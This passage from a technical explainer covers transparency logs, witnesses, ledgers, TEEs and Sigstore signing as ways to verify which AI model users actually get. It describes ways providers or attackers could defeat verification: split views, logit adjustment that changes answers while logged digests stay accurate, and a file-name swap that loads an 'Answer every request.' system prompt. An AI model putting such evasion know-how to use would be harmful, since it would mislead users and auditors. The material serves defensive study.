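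In the ArmoredWitness network, a less clear-cut case, custodians around the world hold 15 small devices that co-sign checkpoints, according to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*. But TrustFabric, the Google team that operates the network, counts itself as the only "reputational unit" behind it. The hardware and software are open source, and a public log records the firmware, so TrustFabric would find it hard to tamper with the devices secretly. A cautious client would still treat the 15 signatures as coming from one organisation.

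A client can also check every signature and still fall far behind. Suppose the institute finds a fault in R4 and the provider logs a notice withdrawing it. An app that never fetches a newer checkpoint will keep accepting R4, with valid co-signatures, for years. Requiring more signatures doesn't prevent this problem, which is called a rollback. But each co-signature includes a time, and the witness is stating that it had seen no larger consistent tree at that moment. The app could therefore reject checkpoints whose co-signatures are more than a day old. Honest witnesses won't renew their signatures on an old checkpoint once they have seen a larger one, so the app would be at most about a day behind.

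Monitors need the same protection, or an operator could show new entries to clients before monitors. The witness protocol doesn't specify how to do this but suggests that monitors may need more co-signatures than clients do. If clients require three signatures out of seven and a monitor requires five fresh ones, at least one witness must have signed for both, because 3 + 5 − 7 = 1. If the monitor required only three, all of them might come from witnesses that haven't received the new checkpoint.

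Co-signatures partly protect a reader who is cut off from the network. Whoever controls the seized iPhone's connection can't forge them, and so can't create a private branch of the log. But the attacker can withhold newer checkpoints, and may be able to set the phone's clock back so that old signatures look recent. A phone with a reliable clock would eventually have to choose between refusing all updates and trusting an outdated checkpoint. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on a computer without an internet connection would face the same choice.

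### Witness networks in 2026

Witnessing works in practice but is still largely at the trial stage. TrustFabric's first network, OmniWitness, followed Go's module log, Sigstore's log, an Android log and several others. Keeping the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date was difficult, which led to the ArmoredWitness devices. Newer witnesses can take their lists from a shared site, witness-network.org. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one that refreshes its lists every 15 minutes. It is meant for trying out new software, and no engineer is on call if it fails. IPng Networks runs witnesses as a courtesy to the community. TrustFabric offers test and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis, while its production witness is still in preparation, according to transparency.dev. The staging witnesses already return quantum-resistant co-signatures.

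Some clients that could use co-signatures don't require them. Treitz found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't check inclusion proofs, so they have no checkpoint on which to look for co-signatures. Sigsum, a project that logs signed digests, included a gossip protocol in its design from the start, and Dahlberg says the method it now promotes is witness co-signing. Sigsum also has a notation that lets a client name its witnesses and state how many must sign.

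Sigstore's Rekor, the log most relevant to AI models, is further behind on witnessing. When Sigstore released Rekor v2, it promised to build witnessing into the log "soon", but v1 remains the default.

### Conflicting checkpoints on record

Public logs have signed conflicting checkpoints, but every documented case looks like an accident. Ayer counts four cases. In 2016 an operator reused a live log's key for a test log, and in 2017 another operator botched a recovery. The other two came from the 2020 mix-up between a test log and a live system.

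Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that a log run by the company Venafi restored an incomplete backup during an Amazon outage. The log had already signed a checkpoint for 90,167 entries, and it then signed one for 90,161 entries that was inconsistent with the first. Nine monitors received the bad checkpoint in the roughly two minutes before Venafi noticed. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency standard, argued against disqualifying the log if Venafi could show that no certificate was missing. Ayer replied that Venafi could never revoke its signature, and that every monitor that received the checkpoint would raise the alarm again.

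To outside observers, the 2020 case looked similar. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, found a newly signed checkpoint for 228,935 entries. The log had passed that size two weeks earlier with a different root hash, and now held more than 454,000 entries. A witness with an up-to-date record would have refused to co-sign both this checkpoint and Venafi's, because each was smaller than one the log had already published. Clients that required co-signatures would then have ignored both checkpoints.

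None of these cases shows an operator deliberately deceiving a chosen victim, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Monitors caught the accidents because the logs sent the bad checkpoints to them. An attacker would send the false branch only to the victim, whose browser doesn't compare checkpoints.

### Google's claim about model signing

In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing AI models and recommended using it with Sigstore. According to the announcement, because Sigstore records signatures in a public log, "split-view attacks are not possible" and every user gets exactly the same model.

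A log alone doesn't guarantee that everyone sees the same version of it. In a later talk, Hayden Blauzvern, a Sigstore maintainer at Google, credits witnesses with preventing split views (Blauzvern, in *The Architecture of Accountability*). Six months after the announcement, Sigstore was still planning to build witnessing into Rekor v2. OmniWitness did follow Sigstore's log, which could help expose a fork. But a user is protected in advance only if the software that verifies the model requires an inclusion proof and enough co-signatures from independent witnesses.

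Even a consistent log doesn't ensure that everyone gets the same model. A publisher, or a thief with the publisher's credentials, can sign two different sets of weights under one model name and log both signatures. Everyone can see both entries, but each user's software accepts whichever set it receives. In Go's module log, anyone can check that each version of a module has only one digest. According to transparency.dev, however, a Sigstore entry records an identity, a certificate and a signature, and only the owner of that identity can tell that a signature is false. If the publisher itself signs two sets of weights, someone else has to find the second signature and establish that both sets were offered as the same model.

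## What blockchains and hardware-protected ledgers add

A witnessed log still has a single operator. Witnesses can stop that operator from showing different histories to different readers, but they can't make it accept an entry or keep its servers running. If the AI provider runs the log and the institute wants to publish a warning about R4, the provider can refuse to add it. In a distributed ledger, several parties keep the record and agree on its contents through a protocol, so no single party controls it. In another approach, one company still runs the machines, but the log's software runs inside TEEs, where the company can't change it.

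People use the word "ledger" for all of these. The table compares their cost, their speed, and what an attacker needs to rewrite them. An entry is final once readers can trust that nobody will reverse it.

| Ledger | Who must be corrupt to rewrite history | Cost of a write | Time until final | Who may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log with one operator and seven witnesses, five of whom must sign | The operator and three witnesses | Almost nothing | Seconds | Anyone the operator accepts |
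| Permissioned blockchain with seven nodes, built to tolerate dishonest ones | Three nodes | The members' server costs | Usually seconds | Anyone the members accept |
| Bitcoin, a public blockchain | Miners with most of the computing power | A fee that rises with demand, from cents to many dollars | About an hour, by convention | Anyone who pays the fee |
| Log inside TEEs | The hardware, its maker, the log's software or those who approve that software | Server costs | Usually well under a second | Anyone the software accepts |

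### Records that several parties agree on

A blockchain groups its entries, called transactions, into blocks. Each block contains the digest of the previous block, so the blocks form a hash chain. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of the chain and agree on which block comes next through a process called consensus.

In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to find a number that gives the next block an unusually low digest. They can only guess, and the network adjusts the difficulty so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes. Nodes follow the chain that took the most work. To remove an old entry, an attacker would have to redo the work for its block and all later blocks while the other miners keep extending the original chain. In practice, this takes more than half of the network's computing power. An entry is never completely final, but each new block makes it harder to remove,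 so people receiving large payments often wait for six blocks.

Permissioned blockchains admit only approved organisations. In one common type, the consortium blockchain, members share responsibility for the ledger and make decisions collectively (Vera-Rivera, 2025, *Decentralizing Trust*). Many permissioned blockchains use Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols, which typically need more than two-thirds of the nodes to be honest and online. Tolerating f faulty nodes takes 3f + 1 nodes in total, so a network of seven can tolerate two, and each decision needs five votes. Requiring five of seven witness signatures on a log gives the same protection against conflicting histories. However, blockchain nodes can replace a block proposer that stops accepting entries, while witnesses can't replace a log operator that does so.

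Some distributed ledgers can't withstand dishonest members. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hyperledger Fabric, a popular system for consortium blockchains, ordered transactions using a protocol called Raft. Raft assumes that nodes fail only by crashing, so a dishonest node can fork the ledger. Fabric has since added an option that tolerates dishonest nodes. *IA-CCF* (2021) notes that adding copies of a permissioned ledger doesn't make it more trustworthy unless more organisations join.

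A consortium for AI models could include rival AI companies, safety institutes and watchdog groups. Each would have to run its own node, or the votes would not be independent. Howard and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many cloud services, whose participants rent machines from the same few companies.

### Logs inside protected hardware

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) does not require every member to run a machine. It keeps copies of a log inside TEEs on several computers. One computer, the primary, adds entries, sends them to the others, and regularly signs the root hash of a Merkle tree that covers the whole log. An entry is committed once most of the computers have a signed root hash that covers it, and users can then request a receipt containing an inclusion proof.

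Because the TEEs prevent the machines' owner from changing the software, CCF's protocol only has to handle crashes. Five computers can tolerate two failures, while a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol would need seven. Howard and colleagues measured about 65,000 writes per second on five computers. In a separate test with one computer and one user, a reply took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, or 2.3 when the computer also had to sign a root hash. These replies arrive before the entry is committed, and the entry can still be lost if the primary fails, so an AI app should wait for a receipt.

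Readers have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, the software, and the members who govern the service. Under CCF's default rules, a majority of members can approve new software. Approved software receives the service's signing key, so a dishonest majority could install a version that signs a false history. CCF can also lose committed entries if most of its computers fail at once and it has to restart from an incomplete copy. The restarted service has a new key, so users can tell that recent entries may be missing.

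*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, presents a Microsoft research system that addresses the rollback problem Sachde described, in which an operator restores an old database for a TEE to use. An operator could do this to make an AI service load an old list of approved models that still includes R4. Nimble stores the log in ordinary cloud storage and runs small programs called endorsers inside TEEs. Each endorser keeps the latest entry and has no command for reverting to an earlier one. When the AI service requests the latest entry, it sends a fresh random number, as in remote attestation. The endorsers sign that number together with the entry, and the service accepts the answer only if enough of them have signed.

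With data held in memory, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests per second, each in under 3 milliseconds. With Microsoft's cloud storage, it handled about 3,000 writes per second at 30 milliseconds each. *Rollbaccine* (2025), which presents a competing system, found that its system was 208 times faster than Nimble in a file-system test where Nimble had to record every change separately instead of in batches. Such a slowdown would matter for a log of every answer a model gives, but hardly for a log of its releases.

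Neither system is designed to withstand someone who can tamper with the hardware. Angel and colleagues state that modern TEEs can't protect against attackers with physical access, and argue that cloud customers already accept this risk. After the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers read encrypted data from the memory connections of recent servers, Intel (2025) repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. The risk is harder to dismiss when an AI provider owns the machines, because outsiders want to check the provider itself.

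Genuine hardware doesn't rule out a split view either. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* warns that a provider can run two correct ledgers, write to one and show users the other, so users also need to know which ledger's key to expect.

### Anchoring a digest in Bitcoin

Anchoring uses a blockchain to prove when a digest existed, without storing the log there. OpenTimestamps, an open-source project that Peter Todd launched in 2016, does this with Bitcoin. Suppose the institute wants to prove the date of its report on R4, which includes the digest of the weights it tested:

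1. The institute's software hashes the report, appends a random 128-bit number and hashes the result. The random number keeps the report's own digest private.
2. The software sends the new digest to public servers called calendars.
3. Each calendar combines the digests it has received into a Merkle tree, puts only the root hash in a Bitcoin transaction, and pays the fee.
4. Once a miner has included the transaction in a block, the institute downloads the rest of its proof.
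5. To check the date, a reader hashes the report and follows the proof up to the calendar's root hash. Bitcoin arranges each block's transactions in another Merkle tree, so the reader continues through that tree and compares the result with the root hash in the block's header.

If a million people share one calendar tree, a $2 transaction fee costs each person 0.0002 cents. The calendar operators can't forge a date, and if they ignore the institute's request, it can pay for its own transaction.

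The proof shows that the digest existed by the time the block was mined. Miners set the block's timestamp, and Bitcoin's rules allow some error, so the date is reliable to within a few hours. The report could be much older than the block. The proof does not show whether the report is true or who wrote it, since anyone with a copy can timestamp it.

A timestamp also doesn't show that the file is the only one of its kind. The provider could anchor the digests of ten models on the same day and later reveal only the model that supports its claims. The other nine digests would look like random data to everyone else.

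A log operator can anchor its checkpoints too. After that, it can't backdate a different history, even if every witness helps. But it can still create a split view by anchoring two conflicting checkpoints and giving the institute the proof for one and the customer the proof for the other. To prevent this, the operator can make each anchoring transaction spend an output of the previous one. Bitcoin doesn't let anyone spend the same output twice, so this chain of transactions can't fork unless Bitcoin itself does. This works only if readers follow the chain instead of accepting any valid timestamp.

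### Approved software lists that control keys

Some blockchains, including Ethereum, can also run programs called smart contracts. Every node runs the same program on the same data, so a contract can enforce rules about who may change a list. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes an open-source system that uses contracts to control which software a TEE service may run. The private AI services of Phala and NEAR AI are built on dstack, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

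The contract controls the software by controlling its keys. A service on dstack needs secret keys to decrypt its data and prove its identity, and gets them from a key management service (KMS) that runs in other TEEs. *PASS* (2026) gives the formula for each application's key:

```
application key = HMAC(root key, application ID)
```

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as well as the data, so only someone with the root key can compute the result. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes what happens when a service starts:

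1. The service's TEE produces an attestation report, which identifies the machine and includes a digest of the application's manifest, a file that lists its software and settings.
2. The KMS checks the report's signature against Intel's certificates.
3. The KMS reads the application's contract to see whether the digest and the machine are on the approved lists.
4. If both are, the KMS releases the keys.

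An AI provider could approve only the software that loads the tested model. If someone started other software, it would receive no keys and couldn't take over the service.

Lit Protocol, a company that manages cryptographic keys for other applications, runs such a system. Its contract is on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Lit Protocol's *Onchain KMS* explains that anyone can look up the current list, the contract's owner and every past approval. Two of four signers must approve any change to the list. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* tells signers to recompute the digest, review the code changes and check that the software's signature is in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, before they record their approval on the blockchain.

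Lit Protocol says that no single party can push code to the service, but it also describes the group of signers as controlled by Lit. The rule therefore protects customers from one rogue employee or one stolen key, but not from the company. Old versions stay on the list until the signers remove them. This lets Lit undo a faulty update quickly, but software with a known flaw can still get keys.

Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends stricter rules: five to seven signers from at least two organisations, two-thirds approval, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect. These protections are optional, and Lit has no delay. In Phala's simplest setup, one administrator can change the list immediately. The administrator can also replace the contract's program, because the steps in Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* make the main KMS contract upgradeable.

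A delay gives outsiders time to object to a bad update, but it also holds up urgent removals. If signers discover a dangerous flaw, the faulty software can keep getting keys for up to three days, while attackers can see from the public queue which version to target.

Zhou and colleagues describe the system's design but report no measurements of its speed or running costs. Other uses for AI are at an earlier stage. A 2025 proposal for an Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, would give AI agents entries in a public registry and let others record the results of checks on them. A publisher could also record a model's lineage on a blockchain by listing the digests of its base model and training data. The blockchain would show when the publisher made these statements, but not whether the model was trained that way. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that an agent's weights, configuration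 and running program each have a separate identity, and that a credential for any of them can't guarantee what the agent will do.

### The oracle problem

A smart contract can only use data that someone gives it. If a provider records the digest of R4, the blockchain's nodes can check the provider's signature and agree on the order of entries, but they can't inspect the machine that answers users. This limitation is called the oracle problem, after oracles, the parties that supply contracts with facts from outside the blockchain. Adding nodes doesn't make those facts more reliable.

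In dstack, the key management service (KMS) links the contract to the machine. Zhou and colleagues call its nodes trusted extensions of the contract, because the contract alone can't verify attestation reports. In the simpler of their two designs, every KMS node has a full copy of the root key, so an attacker who broke into one node could compute every application's key without consulting the contract. The other design splits the root key so that an attacker would have to break into several nodes.

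Readers also have to trust the operating system inside the TEE, because it measures the application and records the result. A malicious operating system could report the approved digest while running different code. For Lit's service, a separate group at Phala approves the operating system, and approval requires only two of its three signers. Someone who checks only Lit's signers would overlook that group.

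A manifest's digest also may not identify the exact software that runs. If the manifest identifies a software image by a version label, the image's publisher can often move that label to different software without changing the manifest or its digest. Phala's claim that nobody can hide a new image behind an old approval therefore holds only if the manifest identifies images by digest, as Lit's does.

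After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. An attacker who extracted a processor's signing key could forge reports that the KMS would accept. The processor would have to be on the list of approved machines, unless the contract's owner allows any machine.

An approved list also does not show what happens to software after it starts. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker ran code on one of its servers in November 2026 through a flaw in its model-serving software. Such an attack does not change the digest on an approved list.

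### When a witnessed log is enough

The provider's claim about R4 needs a record that nobody can alter and that looks the same to everyone. A witnessed log can provide this within seconds, at almost no cost per entry. A public blockchain can too, but it charges a fee, takes longer and reveals the time of every change.

Readers of a blockchain still have to choose whom to trust. They need the right contract address, just as users of a log need the right public key. Few people run their own node, so most read the blockchain through a company's server. That server can give different readers different answers unless their software checks the blockchain's own proofs. If holders of a digital token govern the contract, someone can buy enough tokens to change the rules.

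A blockchain has a clearer advantage when nobody trusts the log operator to accept entries. The institute could publish its warning about R4 on the blockchain by paying a fee, without asking the provider. It could also use a second log with a different operator, as certificate authorities do, but the user's app would have to check both logs. With either approach, a provider that controls the app can make it ignore the warning.

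Contracts can also enforce rules before they accept an entry. A contract could allow only one digest for each model name and version, which would stop a publisher from registering two sets of weights as the same release. A log operator could apply the same rule, but readers would have to trust the operator or check every entry. CCF can also enforce such rules, but readers have to trust its hardware and members.

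A blockchain may also be the better choice when the parties can't agree on a list of witnesses, for instance because they are rival companies or governments. Parties that need only a date that will still be convincing after the log has closed can keep the witnessed log and anchor a checkpoint in Bitcoin from time to time.

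## What a log entry says about a model

Whichever ledger the provider uses, its entry for R4 contains a digest of certain files. Correcting a typo in the licence file changes the folder's digest, although the model answers exactly as before. The digest of the weights stays the same when someone rewrites the system prompt, even though this changes the answers. The provider therefore has to decide which files count as the model before it can log "the tested model".

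### Which files make up the model

The weights are one part of a larger system, and every part in this table can change the system's answers without changing the weights file.

| Part | What it does | How a change affects the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model processes | The model receives different input |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Tone, opinions and refusals can all shift |
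| Retrieved documents | Supply text that the service looks up and adds to the prompt | The model repeats what the documents contain |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights from later training | It can add a skill or remove a refusal |
| Quantization on loading | Lowers the precision of the weights in memory | Small errors can alter some answers |
| Activation steering | Adjusts the model's internal calculations as it runs | It pushes answers towards a chosen trait |
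| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the service picks each token (a word or part of one) | Answers become more or less varied |
| Filters | Block or replace some prompts and answers | Users never see certain answers |
| Serving code | Runs all of the above | It can send some requests to another model |

An outsider can't work out from the answers alone which part has changed, as Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves with a short calculation. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose the tested model would answer A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%, and the provider prefers 20% and 80%. The serving software can add the logarithm of the desired probability divided by the original one to each score:

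```
A:  ln(0.20 / 0.60) = -1.10
B:  ln(0.80 / 0.40) = +0.69
```

The service now gives exactly 20% and 80%. A different set of weights with no adjustment could give the same result. The method works for any target, as long as the original model gives each wanted token a nonzero probability. The logged digest of R4's weights would be accurate, but users would not be getting what the institute tested.

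The provider therefore has to log digests of the system prompt, adapters, settings and serving software as well. Separate digests are more informative than a combined one. If the system prompt changes every week, a combined digest does too, and readers can't tell whether the weights have also changed. Retrieved documents may change by the minute, so the provider can realistically log only the software that fetches them.

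A quantized copy of a model is a new file with its own digest. IBM's *gguf*, for example, automatically converts the company's Granite models into several quantized versions and stores them in separate repositories. A test result for the original weights doesn't necessarily apply to these versions.

### One digest for many files

A downloadable model is usually a folder containing weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the publisher signed each file separately, users could mix signed files. The weights of R4 would pass the check alongside the configuration of R2, even if nobody had tested that combination. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a manifest that lists all the files and their digests.

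The manifest has to include file names and locations. Suppose a tool hashes only the contents, taking the files in alphabetical order, and the serving software reads its system prompt from `prompt.txt`:

```
Folder 1
  prompt.txt    "Refuse dangerous requests."
  unused.txt    "Answer every request."

Folder 2
  backup.txt    "Refuse dangerous requests."
  prompt.txt    "Answer every request."

Digest of the contents, for both folders:
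  H( H("Refuse dangerous requests.") || H("Answer every request.") )
```

The digests match, but the service in Folder 2 loads the instruction to answer everything. A manifest that pairs each file name with its file's digest shows the difference, because `prompt.txt` has a different digest in each folder. File names have also caused problems in practice, including a flaw at Meta. A tool must also mark where each file ends, because if it only joined the contents, files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same digest as files containing "a" and "bc".

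Missing and extra files matter as well. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting a model's configuration file makes verification fail. IBM's instructions for its Granite models also tell users to check for added files. The verification command in those instructions skips two items that belong to the download tool Git, and the signature doesn't protect anything the command skips.

A root hash computed from the manifest can serve as a short name for the whole model. But the result depends on the method. The signing library by Meiklejohn and colleagues can split a large file into chunks, of 1 GB by default, and hash them in parallel:

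```
file digest = H( H(chunk 1) || H(chunk 2) || ... || H(chunk n) )
```

This value differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, and it changes with the chunk size. If the institute and the provider use different methods, identical weights will appear to be different models.

### Signing a model with Sigstore

Signing is meant to stop attackers from replacing a model between the publisher and the user. Besides the 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, Meiklejohn and colleagues list fake accounts that imitated well-known organisations and more than a hundred cases of malware on the site. Some maintainers can change hundreds of models, so a single stolen token could do a lot of damage. A dishonest employee of the site could also swap files directly.

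Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, write that the stable version of the library supports models of any format and size. With Sigstore, it works as follows:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the paths and digests in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the account.
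4. The tool creates a new pair of keys. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the private key.
5. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate is valid for only about ten minutes.
6. The tool signs the manifest and no longer needs the private key, so the publisher has no long-term key that someone could steal.
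7. The tool submits the signature and certificate to Sigstore's Rekor log and receives an inclusion proof.
8. It saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in a small file that the publisher uploads with the model.

To verify the model, a user names the account that should have signed it and the company that confirmed the login. The tool checks the certificate, the signature and the inclusion proof, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The certificate has expired by then, but the log's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while it was valid.

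A user checking a signature has to name the right account, because anyone with an account can get a certificate. An impostor who calls himself "Llama Official" can correctly sign his model under his own email address. A user who checks only that the signature is valid will accept the model.

Hashing takes up most of the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured it on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

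| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing, signing and logging (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 262 | 157.26 | 157.97 |
| Falcon 180B | 334 | 266.03 | 266.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 |

Signing and logging added less than a second for every model. The total time rises sharply when a model doesn't fit in memory and the machine has to read it from disk. The largest model took 32 minutes, which is a small burden for a publisher that does this once per release. A user who verifies the model has to hash the files again, but the other checks add only about 6 milliseconds.

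### What a valid signature proves

A successful check shows that someone who controlled the named account signed exactly these files and that Rekor recorded the signature. It doesn't show how the publisher trained the model or what the model does. CoSAI lists performance, fairness and robustness among the qualities that a signature can't guarantee.

A log entry also doesn't show that the account's owner meant to sign the model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, logging helps a company notice when a rogue insider signs a model in its name. But the company has to search the log for its own accounts.

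If a publisher signs a model only at upload, an insider can alter the weights between training and signing, and the signature will cover the altered files. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and checking the signature just before loading the model.

Making signing more convenient can weaken its protection against stolen credentials. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle vouched for the uploader's identity and signed each model automatically during the upload. Publishers didn't have to learn anything new, but a thief who could upload to someone's account could probably also get a valid signature. The owner would then have to rely mainly on the log to notice the misuse.

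### Who signs models in 2026

Before Sigstore's tool, few publishers signed their models. Hugging Face offers commit signing, which lets publishers sign each change to a model with keys they manage themselves. Earlier studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the site's models used it. The main site for Python software removed a similar feature in 2023 because few developers used it and users couldn't verify many of the signatures.

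Signatures are more common in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, or recorded changes to source code, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. About 99% of these signatures used PGP, an older system in which developers manage their own keys, and only 0.02% used Sigstore or conventional certificates. The count understates Sigstore's overall use because it leaves out developers who use it to sign finished packages instead of commits.

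Several companies now sign their models:

- NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented in June 2025.
- IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which account to expect. It still calls the feature experimental and warns that updates may break it.
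- Red Hat lets customers check the signatures on Granite models with its public key.

OpenSSF also counts Kaggle among the sites that have integrated OMS, although it describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype.

A model can be signed without being logged. OMS works with Sigstore, ordinary certificates and plain keys. NVIDIA instructs users to check signatures against the company's own certificate, and its instructions include no step for consulting a transparency log. Such a signature protects the download from tampering, but a special version signed for one customer would leave no public record. Users also have to verify the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's model-serving software automatically checks downloads for errors, but that verifying the signature is a separate step.

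All of these signatures cover files that people can download. R4's users receive only answers, so they have no model files to hash. If the weights are secret, outsiders also can't inspect what the logged digest stands for.

### Commitments to training data

Once a model has an exact identity, its publisher can attach other claims to it. A novelist might want to know whether a company trained its model on her book, while the company wants to keep its dataset secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the company publish a digest that commits it to the whole dataset. The company could later prove that a particular item is or isn't in the dataset without revealing the rest.

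A Merkle tree can prove absence if its entries are in sorted order. If *Emma* and *Ulysses* are neighbours in the tree, *Middlemarch* can't be there, because it would have to come between them. However, this proof reveals two books that are in the dataset. The proposal hides them by scattering the items and disguising the leaves:

```
position = H( VRF(secret key, item) )
leaf     = H( item, random number )
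```

A verifiable random function (VRF) gives each item a random-looking value that only the company can compute but anyone can check with the company's public key. The function raises a hash of the item to a secret power, and the company proves that it used the same power to make the public key. Each item has exactly one valid position, so the company can't deny having the novel by pointing to an empty position that belongs to another book. The random number in the leaf prevents outsiders from hashing well-known books and searching for matches.

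When the novelist asks about her book, the company proves which position in the tree belongs to the book and whether it holds an entry. She can't check this herself because only the company holds the secret key. In tests, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

The proof applies only to an exact item. If the company trained on a copy of the novel with one word changed, it could truthfully prove that the original was absent. If each item in the tree is a whole dataset, a proof about a single book isn't possible.

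The commitment also doesn't show what the company trained on, since the company could leave the novel out of the tree and train on it anyway. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest showing the training records to a trusted regulator, training inside a TEE, or using zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In 2025 they found no zero-knowledge system that could handle large models at a reasonable cost. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that proofs about data, training and answers are of limited use until they can be linked. Otherwise a company could present a valid proof about one model's data with a valid proof about another model's answers.

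### Test results tied to a digest

A safety score is more useful if nobody can attach it to the wrong model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test for a company that won't share its weights and an auditor who won't share the questions:

1. Both parties use remote attestation to check that a TEE is running the expected software.
2. The company sends its encrypted weights to the TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
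3. The TEE hashes everything it has received, runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the digests of the model, the test code and the questions.
5. The statement goes into a transparency log.

Anyone who has the digest of R4 can then look up its score, and the company can't claim that score for other weights. The company never learns the questions, so it can't train the model to pass.

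The prototype was slow and expensive because its TEE had no access to graphics processors. It ran a quantized version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three tests. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect TEEs with graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

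The full model didn't fit in the TEE's limited memory, so the design lets a TEE make a quantized copy for the audit and log a statement that links the two models' digests. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the company could then serve the full model and use the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But the statement proves only that the copy was made from the full model, and the two may behave differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the quantized model scored 51.4% and the full-precision model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

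Such an audit works only for tests that a program can run and score. If the institute's experts question a model by hand, they have no program to load into a TEE. They can still sign a report that includes the model's digest, but readers have to trust that they tested that model.

### A common format for signed statements

The institute's report needs a place where users will find it next to the provider's entry for R4. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a design for this purpose, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how it works:

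1. An issuer writes a statement about an artifact, such as a list of components, a test report or a withdrawal notice. If the document is too large or too sensitive, the statement can contain just its digest.
2. The issuer adds its own name and an identifier for the artifact, called the subject, and signs the result.
3. A log operator checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
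4. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof, which readers can check offline.

Sigstore's model-signing tool records that a publisher signed a set of files. SCITT is broader because any number of issuers can make statements about the same artifact, including conflicting ones. The provider could register R4, the institute could add its test results, and another laboratory could dispute them. The same statement can also go into several logs.

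A provider that ran its own log could still refuse the institute's statements, but outsiders could see a policy of refusing them, since the standard requires operators to log their policies. The standard also requires operators to show all readers a single history but lets each operator choose how to ensure this, so a receipt alone doesn't rule out a split view.

Readers can miss statements about a model if issuers register them under different subjects. If the provider uses "R4" and the institute uses "R4-preview", a search for one won't find the other. The model's root hash would be a natural subject, if everyone computes it the same way. Even then, Birkholz and colleagues caution that registration proves only who made a statement. An issuer can register something false, or register favourable results and leave out the rest.

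Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore in 2025, noting that SCITT was at an early stage and not yet suitable for production. SCITT's architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. The working group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, shows that editors are preparing a second standard on how programs communicate with a log. The IETF's steering group is due to consider a receipt format for Microsoft's CCF on December 17, 2026.

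The list also has 39 related documents, many of them about AI. They include proposals to log model weight releases, the criteria for an evaluation before it starts, and AI agents' actions. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted these as standards.

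## How a logged digest is tied to the machine that answers

A provider can log all of R4's digests correctly and still answer its users with a cheaper model. The log operator and the witnesses see what the provider submits but not its servers, so evidence about the running model has to come from the machine that runs it. That evidence also has to reach the user's app before the app sends a message, because the user can't take back a message sent to the wrong machine.

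### The exchange before the first message

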